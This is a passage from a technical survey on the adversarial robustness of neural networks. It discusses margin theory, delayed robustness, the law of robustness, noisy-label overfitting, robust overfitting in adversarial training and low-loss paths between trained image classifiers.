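Under the theorem, the direction of the weights also approaches a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This problem is equivalent to finding the largest normalised margin. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. For a linear classifier, such a point is the best solution, but for a deeper network it may not even be a local optimum.

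For a fully connected ReLU network, the normalised margin is a lower bound on the Euclidean distance from a training example to the decision boundary. Training longer therefore raises this lower bound, but the theorem does not show that the distance itself increases.

### Robustness at extremely small losses

Lyu and Li tested this on MNIST with a convolutional network that had four layers of weights. With a constant learning rate, training slows down because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. They therefore made the learning rate inversely proportional to the loss and saved the network at five points of one run:

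| Passes through the data | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The last loss is too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent, so the program stored its logarithm. These losses imply that the smallest margin grew roughly a hundredfold during the run. The normalised margin grew 21-fold, so most of the increase came from a better weight direction and the rest from larger weights.

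They then used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the closest misclassified image in Euclidean distance. On the training images, robustness increased with each network from the first to the fourth. The fifth was clearly more robust than the first at every distance, but at some distances above 0.3 it was little or no better than the second, third or fourth. On the test images, the five networks were almost indistinguishable for changes shorter than 0.2. A change that small, spread evenly over a 28-by-28 image, alters each pixel by less than two of the 255 brightness steps. For larger changes, the later networks again did better.

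This is good evidence that robustness can improve during a training run, since the networks share the same architecture, data and starting weights. But robustness did not rise in proportion to the normalised margin, which grew 2.6-fold between the fourth and fifth networks with little gain in robustness. Lyu and Li suggest that the local Lipschitz constant also changed during training, so the function may have become steeper as its margins grew.

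The practical benefit is small. All five networks had already fitted the training data, and the first had a loss far lower than most people would train to. With an ordinary constant learning rate of 0.01, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes. The faster schedule reached that margin between passes 107 and 935.

### Delayed robustness

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, report a larger effect at more ordinary training lengths. A network "groks" when it starts to classify new data well long after it has fitted its training data. They looked for a similar delay in robustness by attacking the test images throughout training. They used projected gradient descent, the same kind of small-step attack as Wong and Kolter, with l∞ bounds from 0.03 to 0.20.

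On 1,000 MNIST images, a four-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons per layer began to resist the attack after about 10,000 training steps. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) began to resist it after about the same number of steps, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate under attack as on unaltered test images. Unlike the CIFAR-10 training, the MNIST training used a weight penalty, so its loss has a minimum.

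The CIFAR-10 result would be remarkable for a network never trained on adversarial examples, but the attack may have been too weak to establish it. The attack used ten steps of 0.0156, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.156 from its starting point. Unless it started from a random point, it could not reach the bounds of 0.16 and 0.20. Long training can also make the gradient that the attack follows vanish. In single-precision arithmetic, the probabilities of the wrong classes round to zero once their scores are about 100 below the correct class's. The gradient is then zero, so the attack has no direction to move in, even if a nearby input would fool the network.

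Humayun and colleagues partly checked for this by using AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks. Accuracy under AutoAttack also rose in a run where generalisation was delayed, so the effect is probably not entirely an artefact. Formally verifying the saved networks would give a firmer answer.

Their explanation relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. They estimated how many borders between linear pieces pass close to each example. This number usually fell at first, rose while the network fit the training data, and then fell again just before robustness appeared. By then the borders had moved away from the examples and towards the decision boundary. Late in one MNIST run, two small squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 linear pieces, while two squares of the same size further away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

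Large linear pieces make a network simpler around its training examples, but they do not by themselves make it robust, because a network that is linear but steep is still easy to attack. Humayun and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the borders move so late.

The effect depends on the architecture, despite the "always" in the title. With batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values during training and is standard in many image networks, robustness either did not appear or appeared much later. In another run, robustness repeatedly rose and fell, so training longer did not always make the network more robust. Ordinary grokking, which concerns accuracy on new data rather than under attack, can also fail to occur. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), none of five four-layer networks grokked within 400,000 steps.

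Training longer may also be unnecessary. *GrokAlign* (2025) reports that limiting the norm of the Jacobian during training can bring on grokking sooner and make a network more robust. Because this limit changes the training objective, the result supports the idea that less steep functions are more robust, but it doesn't show that a lower loss is enough.

### A larger margin with a shorter distance

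The normalised margin is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and the actual distance can be much greater. One network can therefore have a larger normalised margin than another but a shorter distance to the boundary. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example simple enough to calculate by hand.

Suppose there are 100 inputs with 100 features each, all of length 10 and at right angles to each other. Half are labelled +1 and half −1. Two networks each have 100 hidden ReLU neurons, one for each input. Each neuron's weight vector points towards its own input, and the neuron's output weight is that input's label. The first network has weight vectors of length 0.2 and biases of −1. The second has weight vectors of length 0.1 and no biases. On its own input, a neuron outputs 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 in the first network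 and 0.1 × 10 = 1 in the second, so both networks give every input a margin of 1.

In the first network, the neurons for the other 99 inputs have an incoming value of −1, and none can become active unless the input moves by at least 5. In the second network, their incoming value is 0, so even a tiny step can activate them. An attacker can move an input labelled +1 towards all 50 inputs labelled −1, which activates 50 neurons. Each lowers the score a little, and together they bring it to zero after a short move.

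The squared weight norms are 204 and 101. Rebalancing the weights between the two layers leaves the function unchanged and reduces the second norm to 20, while the first stays at 204. The comparison is then:

| Network | Squared weight norm | Normalised margin | Shortest change that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| With biases | 204 | 0.0049 | 5 |
| Without biases | 20 | 0.05 | 1.4 |

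The second network has ten times the normalised margin but less than a third of the distance. The biases make the first network robust by keeping the neurons for other inputs inactive, but they also add to its weight norm. Training that favours a large normalised margin therefore also favours removing them. The gap in distance grows with the number of features. With 10,000 features and as many inputs, the distance is 50 for the first network and still about 1.4 for the second.

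### Proofs that training can end at a non-robust network

The example shows that margin and distance can conflict. Vardi and colleagues also prove that training can favor margin at the expense of distance. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained on m inputs of length √d in d dimensions, where the inputs are nearly at right angles to each other and both labels are common. At every KKT point of the margin problem, a perturbation of order √(d/m) is enough to flip the predicted label of any training input. A robust network exists for the same data, and flipping its predictions takes a perturbation of order √d. If m grows in proportion to d, the perturbation needed to flip the trained network's predictions stays about the same size, while the one needed for the robust network keeps growing.

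The same perturbation works for every training example, except that its sign may change. Its direction is that of the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its label, so an attacker with the training data can calculate it without seeing the network. The result holds for any number of hidden neurons and any starting weights from which gradient flow brings the loss to zero.

The theorem requires fewer examples than features, but experiments found the same vulnerability with more. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random inputs with d features, for d from 100 to 1,000, until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. With up to d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 for 1,000 features), a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predicted label of every example whose margin was within 10% of the smallest. At least 92% of the examples met this condition. Changing the number of hidden neurons from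 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

This first theorem is about training examples with no structure. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new examples from clustered data. There are k clusters, and all examples in a cluster share a label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other, and examples scatter randomly around them.

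For example, suppose there are a million features and 1,600 clusters, half with each label. The centres are exactly at right angles to one another, each 1,000 from the origin, and the random scatter has a standard deviation of 0.001 per feature. The clusters are then very well separated, because the centres are about 1,414 apart and a typical example is about 1 from its own centre.

The robust network has one hidden neuron per cluster. Its weight vector is 4/d times the cluster's centre, its bias is −2, and its output weight is the cluster's label. At the centre, this neuron outputs 4 − 2 = 2, and every other neuron has an incoming value of −2. The weight vectors have length 0.004, so no perturbation shorter than 2/0.004 = 500 can flip the label at the centre. When d is large enough, the theorem guarantees that flipping the label of almost any new example takes a perturbation longer than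 √d/8, or 125.

A linear classifier can also separate these clusters. Its weight vector is the sum of all the centres, each multiplied by its label, divided by d. This gives every centre a margin of 1, but the weight vector has length √(k/d) = 0.04, so a perturbation of length 25 can bring the score to zero. The linear classifier responds to all 1,600 cluster directions at once, whereas the robust network responds to only one at a time.

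Frei and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow behaves like the linear classifier in this respect. If the loss falls low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, its weights converge in direction to those of a network that classifies new examples well but changes its answer after a perturbation of order √(d/k). In the example, that is 25 times an unspecified constant. Even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would be more robust, because an attacker would have to move an input about 700, half the distance between two clusters.

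These proofs are consistent with the experiments in which robustness improved during training. Frei and colleagues compare the network at the end of a run with the most robust network of the same kind, while Lyu and Li compare it with the same network earlier in the run. A network could become steadily more robust and still finish far less robust than its architecture allows. The proofs show that driving the loss to zero is not enough to make a network robust, even when the classes are well separated and the network fits the labels perfectly. Because they cover only the KKT points where a run can end, they leave open whether robustness rises or falls before then.

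Both theorems apply only to two-layer networks, Euclidean perturbations and data with very little overlap in direction. Photographs overlap more than this, so the proofs identify a possible cause of adversarial examples in image networks but do not show that it is the main one. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent can lead each neuron to learn an average of several cluster centres. They report the same tendency in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is some evidence that this cause matters in practice.

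### Changing the activation, and the cost of waiting

The outcome depends on the activation function. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) again uses clustered data but replaces the ReLU with a polynomial version. The neurons then tend to learn the centres of individual clusters, much like those in the robust network above, and the trained network withstands attacks of a fixed radius that would defeat the ReLU network. A network with a low loss can therefore be robust or fragile, depending on which solutions the architecture favours.

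Even when training moves towards the most robust solution, it may take a very long time to reach it. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) study a ReLU network with two hidden neurons and two training examples, at −1 and 1 on a line. The most robust decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both examples. They prove that gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but that for almost all starting weights its distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time.

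The boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where w and b are the weights and biases of the two neurons. During training, the numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, so the boundary approaches its best position, 0, only because the denominator grows like ln t, where t is the number of training steps. If the constant is 1 and smaller terms are ignored, the boundary is 0.11 from its best position when the loss is 10⁻⁴ and 0.05 from it when the loss is 10⁻⁸. Reaching the lower loss takes 10,000 times as many steps.

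Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate "prohibitively slow" and expect larger networks to be no faster, although they prove the rate only for this network. But in the example, the network already has 89% of the best possible distance at the first point. The slow rate is a bigger problem when the starting weights put the boundary far from its best position. With a constant of 5, the boundary would still be 0.54 away at a loss of 10⁻⁴ and 0.27 away at 10⁻⁸.

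## Overfitting: lower training loss with less robustness

The networks that became more robust during long training had learned from images with mostly correct labels. When some labels are wrong, a network can lower its training loss past a certain point only by fitting those labels, which can make it easier to attack. Adversarial training has a related problem. Its objective is the loss on attacked training images, but after a certain point a lower loss on these goes with worse robustness on new images.

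### The law of robustness

Noise in the labels limits how well any predictor can do on new data. Suppose the true classes are +1 and −1, but a random 10% of the labels have the wrong sign. The best prediction for an input of class +1 is then the average label, 0.8, and its expected squared error is 0.36. This is the noise level σ², the average variance of the label for a given input. A network can get its training error below σ² only by fitting the noise.

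Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a function that fits the noise must be steep somewhere unless the network is very large. Take n training examples with d features each, and a network with p parameters. If its average squared error on the training data is at most σ² − g, its Lipschitz constant is at least

constant × (g/σ) × √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, this holds at once for every function that the network can compute, so it covers distinct minima as well as different points of one training run. The main conditions are:

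- The labels contain noise, so σ² is above zero.
- A small change in the parameters changes the output only slightly, and the parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d.
- The inputs are independent draws from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions.

Isoperimetry means that a function without steep slopes gives nearly the same output for most inputs. If the function's Lipschitz constant is L, its output differs from its mean by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant of the distribution. With d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 12.4, the probability of a difference greater than 1 is below 0.0001. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that isoperimetry no longer improves on a standard inequality for bounded functions when L is above √(d/c), which is about 55 here.

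To fit random labels of 1 and −1, a function has to be far from its mean at many of the training inputs. A fixed function fits all the labels with probability roughly exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can compute only about exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. So one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, if L is at least about √(nd/p).

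CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so nd is 153.6 million. √(nd/p) is then about 12 for a network with one million parameters and about 1 for a network with 154 million. These figures leave out the constant and the factor g/σ. In the example with 10% wrong labels, g/σ is 0.6 for a network that fits every label.

A large enough network can fit noisy labels and still be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke construct a function that is zero except for a smooth bump around each training input, whose height is that input's label. If the inputs are far enough apart, the function's Lipschitz constant does not grow with n or d. Specifying the function takes n(d + 1) numbers, again about 154 million here, so the law is close to the best possible. The construction also means that a low training loss does not determine how steep a network is.

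Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so the relevant d may be far below 3,072. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. With d = 40, the figure for one million parameters would fall from 12 to 1.4. They also compare the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, where adversarially trained networks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters if the effective dimension is between 15 and 150. They call this comparison "highly speculative".

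Other versions of the law relax its conditions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers any distribution with bounded inputs, but its lower bound is only of order n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound is almost uninformative.

The law also has little bearing on the Iris survey. With 150 flowers, four features and about 1,503 parameters, √(nd/p) is only 0.6, so a network could fit noisy labels without being steep.

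### From a steep slope to a successful attack

The Lipschitz constant is a function's steepest slope anywhere, so a lower bound on it does not show where steep slopes are or how common they are. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy labels even if its average squared gradient is exponentially small. An attacker who starts from a typical input may then find no steep slope nearby.

The slopes in the CIFAR-10 example are also too small to guarantee a successful attack. The law applies to inputs scaled to a diameter of about 1. An attacker who changes every pixel by 8/255, a common l∞ bound, moves the image by about 3% of that diameter. Even if the slope were 12.4 everywhere, the output would change by at most 0.39, but flipping the prediction for an image with a fitted label of 1 or −1 requires a change of 1. The law gives only a lower bound on the slope, so the network may be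 steeper.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study how the law relates to robustness on new data, which Bubeck and Sellke called an open problem. They use the worst squared error within a distance ε of each input. An attack can change the output by at most Lε, so the average worst-case loss on the training data is at most (√(clean loss) + Lε)². On new data, the loss is at least σ² with or without an attack. The gap between the two is therefore at least

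σ² − (√(clean loss) + Lε)²

With σ² = 0.36, a clean training loss of 0.04 and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.27. But this does not show that fitting the noise made the network less robust. A network that ignored the noise would also have a loss of at least 0.36 on new data, and its gap would be smaller only because its training loss was higher. The guaranteed gap comes entirely from ordinary overfitting, since it would be 0.32 without an attack.

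More and colleagues also derive an ε-dependent lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of functions with a small worst-case loss. If we ignore constants, the bound is positive only when g exceeds n^(−1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is 0.996 and g cannot exceed 1, so the bound is almost always trivial. They report no experiments, and their results are for the squared loss.

### Wrong labels near correct inputs

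*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal et al., 2020) shows directly that fitting wrong labels can let an attack succeed. The paper assumes that balls of diameter ε cover much of the data, that all the inputs in a ball belong to one true class, and that each training label is flipped with a small probability. With enough training examples, every ball is likely to contain at least one mislabeled example. A classifier that fits every label gives the wrong answer at that point, and an attacker who can move an input by up to ε can reach it from anywhere in the ball.

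For example, suppose 100 equally likely balls cover all the data and 1% of the labels are wrong. With about 76,000 training examples, there is a 95% chance that every ball contains a wrong label. Any classifier with zero training error then has an adversarial error of 100%. It could still be perfectly accurate on new data if it were wrong only at the mislabelled examples. A practical attack would be unlikely to find such isolated points, but real networks usually get some nearby inputs wrong too.

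Photographs are unlikely to meet these conditions at the usual perturbation bounds. In the example, each ball contains about 760 training examples, all within ε of one another. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and probably few pairs differ by less than 8/255 in every pixel.

Sanyal and colleagues also construct a problem in which the classifier with more training errors is more robust. The inputs lie on a line, each within 1/4 of a whole number, and the correct label depends on that number's binary digits. Some of the training labels are wrong. One family of classifiers uses the digits and cannot fit the wrong labels. Given enough examples, the classifier in this family with the fewest training errors makes no mistakes on new data, even under perturbations of almost 1/4. Another family divides the line into intervals and can fit every label. Some of these classifiers also make no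 mistakes on unaltered new data, but any that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least 10%.

In MNIST experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, adversarial error increased with the share of wrong labels when the networks fitted all of them. They also found mislabelled images in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. Adversarially trained networks did not fit some of these images, or some unusual images with correct labels. But wrong labels are not the only cause of adversarial examples, and removing them did not make ordinary networks robust.

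Random label flips may exaggerate the problem. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger version of the theorem for random flips, but reports that human labellers' mistakes harmed robustness less than random flips did in experiments.

### Stopping early in very wide networks

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) prove in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* that longer training can make a robust network vulnerable. They compare earlier and later points of the same training run, using ordinary squared loss with no attack or weight penalty in the objective.

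The networks are so wide that training barely changes any single weight. As the width goes to infinity, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) determines how the output changes during training. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. Because the kernel stays fixed, the output at any time during training has an exact formula.

In this formula, the labels are a sum of patterns across the training inputs. By time t, the network has fitted a share 1 − exp(−κt) of each pattern, where κ is that pattern's rate. Smooth patterns have high rates, while much of the noise is in jagged patterns with low rates. At t = 10, for example, the network has fitted over 99.99% of a pattern with rate 1 but only 1% of one with rate 0.001. By t = 5,000, it has fitted 99% of the second pattern too. Stopping training at the right time therefore leaves most of the noise unfitted.

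Hou and colleagues assume that:

- The inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube, with a probability density that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere.
- The number of features d stays fixed as the number of examples n grows.
- Each label is the value of a true function plus independent noise with a mean of zero.
- The true function has smoothness s greater than d/2, where s is roughly the number of derivatives it has.

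They measure adversarial risk by the largest squared difference between the network's output at a perturbed input and the true function's value at the original input, averaged over inputs and training sets. If training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), this risk is at most of the order

n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + ε^(2·min(1, s))

No other method can achieve a better order for all functions of this smoothness, even with adversarial training. The first term is the error from learning from noisy data, and the second is the error added by the attack. Ignoring constants, with one feature, s = 1 and 1,000 examples, the stopping time is 100 and the first term is 0.01. If ε is 0.05, the second term is 0.0025.

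If training never stops, the network approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, the function that fits every noisy label with the smallest norm in the kernel's function space. Hou and colleagues prove that, if the noise is Gaussian and the true function is bounded, this interpolant's adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(nε^d). The quantity nε^d is roughly the number of training inputs within the attacker's reach, and the risk grows without limit if this number does.

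This happens because the attacker can move to the training input with the largest noise within reach. With 1,000 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.05, a typical input has about 100 of them within reach. The largest of 100 squared Gaussian errors is on average about 8 times the noise variance, and the largest of 10,000 is about 16 times. The risk therefore grows slowly, roughly doubling when the number of inputs within reach is squared.

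The same lower bound holds at any time after n^(6/d + 1). With one feature and 1,000 examples, this threshold is 10²¹, compared with a stopping time of 100. With five features and s = 3, it is about 4 million, compared with 43. The proofs do not show when between these two times the risk starts to rise.

Low error on new data does not prevent this failure. Hou and colleagues add a spike to a kernel and make it narrower and lower as n grows. The interpolant can then fit the noise with thin spikes at the training inputs. Its ordinary error goes to zero when the true function is smooth, but an attacker can move an input onto a spike, and the adversarial risk grows without limit. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds a similar contrast between ordinary and adversarial risk, although Hou and colleagues note that its assumptions effectively reduce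 the network to a linear model.

In their experiments, adversarial risk first fell and then rose as training continued. They tested two artificial problems, with one and five features, and a medical dataset that uses ten measurements to predict the progression of diabetes. The risk rose sharply in the one-feature problem and levelled off at a high value in the other two. They also trained an actual network, with 100,000 hidden neurons, on 10 noisy examples with one feature. When stopped early, the network followed the true function smoothly, but by the end of training it had sharp peaks at the noisy examples.

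These results show that a lower training loss does not always improve robustness. They do not carry over directly to image classification, because an attacker's perturbation is usually too small to turn one training image into another, the labels are classes instead of noisy numbers, and real networks change their kernel as they learn.

### Robust overfitting in adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbation of each training example, and usually approximates that perturbation with projected gradient descent. Under an l∞ bound, this attack starts from a random perturbation and repeats two operations:

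1. Move each feature by a small fixed amount, in the direction that increases the loss.
2. Move any feature whose total change exceeds ε back to the bound.

Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed inputs. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that after a certain point, the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling while the loss on perturbed test images rises. The paper calls this robust overfitting.

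On CIFAR-10, with an l∞ bound of 8/255, the robust test error reached its lowest value of 43.2% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, at 100 passes through the data. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%. The same thing happened on the other datasets, which included SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes:

| Dataset | l∞ bound | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
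|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The final figures are averages over the last five passes. The ImageNet figure is less certain than the others because it varied by about 9 percentage points between passes. Under an l2 bound of 128/255, the increase was smaller, from 28.4% to 31.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.2% to 26.4% on SVHN.

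All these errors were measured with attacks, so they are lower bounds on the true robust error. The increase in measured error is unlikely to come entirely from the attack becoming more effective during training, because the loss the attack achieved on the training images was falling at the same time.

Robust overfitting also affects other forms of adversarial training. In Rice and colleagues' reproduction of TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness, robust test error on CIFAR-10 fell to 44.1% but rose to 50.6% by the end of training. The original TRADES result of 43.4% came from a point before the end of training. When Rice and colleagues also chose the best point for ordinary adversarial training, its error was slightly lower, at 42.3%, with the same architecture and attack. Much of the apparent progress from newer methods therefore came from the choice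 of when to stop training.

### Remedies

Choosing the best point in training by its test error makes the result look slightly too good. Rice and colleagues avoided this by holding out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation and choosing the network that best resisted attacks on them. For a smaller network, an 18-layer ResNet, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% from choosing by test error.

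The paper compared early stopping with several other remedies on the same architecture. Among these remedies, cutout hides part of each training image, mixup trains on blends of two images, and the semi-supervised method adds 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

| Remedy | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with validation | 46.7% | 46.9% |
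| Penalty on absolute weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Semi-supervised | 40.2% | 47.1% |

For early stopping, the last column gives the error at the point chosen using validation data. No other remedy had a lower error at the end of training. The semi-supervised method had a much lower error at its best point, but its error varied widely from pass to pass, so it also needed early stopping.

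The result for squared weights is relevant to the Iris survey, where the lower minima may have been less sensitive because their weights were smaller. In adversarial training, even the best-tuned weight penalty did not prevent robust overfitting. A strong enough penalty did, but it also kept the network from learning the task well.

Reducing the learning rate more gradually did not solve the problem either. Robust error changed more smoothly, but its lowest value was higher than with a sudden reduction.

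Larger networks were generally more robust on the test images, both at their best point and at the end of training. But at every size, robustness ended below its peak. More parameters and more training both help a network fit its training data, but only more parameters improved robustness here. This agrees with the law of robustness, under which a larger network can fit the same data with a smoother function.

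### Why longer adversarial training may fail

Researchers still disagree about the cause of robust overfitting. In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2023; journal version 2025), Fu and Wang again study networks in the kernel limit. For the squared loss, they find that adversarial training adds a matrix to the formula for the network's output, whose effect fades as training continues. The network ends up the same as one trained without any attack, so it loses the robustness it had gained.

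Part of this fading may come from how Fu and Wang model the attack. They move the input at a speed proportional to the gradient of the loss, rather than limiting the perturbation to a fixed bound. With the squared loss, this gradient shrinks as the network's error shrinks, so the attack weakens as the network fits the data unless the attack's learning rate increases to compensate. The attack that Rice and colleagues used takes steps of a fixed size and does not weaken in this way.

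The CIFAR-10 network also kept some of its robustness. At the end of training, it still classified 48.6% of the attacked test images correctly, whereas an ordinarily trained network usually fails on nearly all of them. Fu and Wang's theory could describe the direction of the change without explaining its size in practice. They also describe an earlier analysis of two-layer convolutional networks, in which the networks gradually memorise random noise in individual images during adversarial training. That explanation is closer to the results on noisy labels.

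A large perturbation bound can cause a different problem, where even the network with the lowest training objective is useless. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) uses an example with a single input, x = 1, and a single weight, θ, to show how the bound changes the objective. The loss is ln(1 + exp(θx)), so without an attack it falls as θ becomes more negative.

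With a bound of 0.6, the attacker can reduce the input to 0.4, and a negative θ still lowers the loss, but more slowly. With a bound of 1.2, the attacker can change the input to −0.2, and a negative θ then raises the loss. A positive θ also raises it, so the minimum is at θ = 0, where the network gives the same output for every input. Like the trivial minimum in the exclusive-or survey, it is insensitive to perturbations but cannot classify anything.

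Liu and colleagues prove that the same happens to any linear classifier if the bound is large enough. In their experiments with deep networks, larger bounds made it harder for training to leave its starting point, and some runs ended with a constant classifier. Larger bounds also led to sharper minima, which matters because some researchers have proposed flatness as a remedy for robust overfitting.

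As of 2026, the problem remains unsolved. Researchers have tried smoothing the training process and changing which adversarial examples the network learns from, but More and colleagues describe the gap between robust training error and robust test error as a persistent challenge.

### When a lower loss still helps

In adversarial training, a lower objective usually makes a network more robust on its training images, provided the attack comes close to the worst perturbation. The last of the four premises fails because this robustness does not carry over to new images. Noisy labels can make an earlier premise fail, since fitting a wrong label can make correctly labelled training inputs nearby vulnerable. A lower ordinary loss can therefore reduce robustness even on the training data.

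Lowering the ordinary loss still improves robustness while the network is learning the true pattern and has fitted little of the noise. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, adversarial risk fell during this early phase. If the labels are correct, robustness may keep improving long after the network has fitted them, as it did in Lyu and Li's MNIST run.

The adversarial objective can also be very low without harming robustness on new data. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that large networks exist with almost no adversarial training error and good robustness on new data. The result requires good-quality data, well-separated classes and perturbations that are not too large. But the proof constructs these networks directly, so it does not show that training would find them.

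Robust error on validation images is the best guide to when to stop training. Accuracy on unaltered images is not enough, since a network can become more accurate on them while becoming easier to attack. The validation attack should also be at least as strong as the one used in training, or a network that has only learned to resist a weak attack may look robust.

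## Networks with equal training loss and different robustness

Large image networks usually reach nearly the same training loss from any random start, so how low their minima are can explain little about which of them resist attacks. To find another explanation, some researchers follow paths of low loss between trained networks and attack the networks along those paths. Others measure flatness, which is how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum.

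### Paths of low loss between trained networks

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, trained each of several image networks ten times from different random starts. The results were different functions, since any two of the deeper networks had at most 70% of their errors in common. Draxler and colleagues then searched for the path between two such networks whose highest point has the lowest possible loss. They used a version of the nudged elastic band without springs:

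1. Place a few points at equal distances on the straight line between the two networks.
2. Move every point downhill at right angles to the path, and space the points evenly again after each step.
3. After 1,000 or 2,000 steps, compute the loss at nine places between each pair of neighbouring points. Insert a new point wherever the loss is much higher than its neighbours suggest.
4. Repeat this for 14 rounds, with smaller steps in the later ones.

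The third step matters because checking too few points along a path can make its loss look lower than it is. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* reports valleys so sharply curved that the loss between neighbouring points was much higher than at the points.

The search can get stuck on a poor path, but a detour through a third network may be lower. Draxler and colleagues repeatedly looked for such detours around the worst paths they had found. Their results included:

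| Network and dataset | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.0022 | 0.0141 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
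| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.0428 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

ResNets and DenseNets are deep networks with shortcut connections between layers. The loss along their paths rises to as much as eight times the loss at the ends, but the loss at the ends is usually small. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-20's loss first fell below 0.0324 after 104 of its 136 passes through the data.

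Calling one of these networks "lower" than another means little. The training losses of the ten ResNet-20 networks had a standard deviation of less than 10%, or about 0.0016. Along the path between two of them, the loss rises by ten times that amount, yet the networks on the path are almost as accurate as those at its ends. Draxler and colleagues conclude that the minima are better seen as parts of one connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of separate valleys. They also put "minima" in quotation marks when discussing the results of ordinary training, which may simply have stopped somewhere in this region.

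### Why small networks keep their barriers

A spare neuron can remove a barrier between two minima. Draxler and colleagues show this with the exclusive-or problem and a network with two hidden neurons. Swapping the two neurons gives another minimum, but if each gradually turns into the other, the network misclassifies at least one input on the way. With a third neuron, the two can swap roles one at a time. The third neuron takes over the second's role, the second takes over the first's, and the first then takes over the role held by the third.

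In a ReLU network, one neuron's function can be transferred to another without raising the objective, even if the objective includes a penalty on squared weights. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights w and an outgoing weight a. We can replace it with two neurons, one with weights √θ·w and √θ·a, and the other with √(1−θ)·w and √(1−θ)·a. They contribute shares θ and 1 − θ of the original output, and their squared weights add up to the original sum. Raising θ from 0 to 1 therefore transfers the function from the second neuron to the first without changing the objective.

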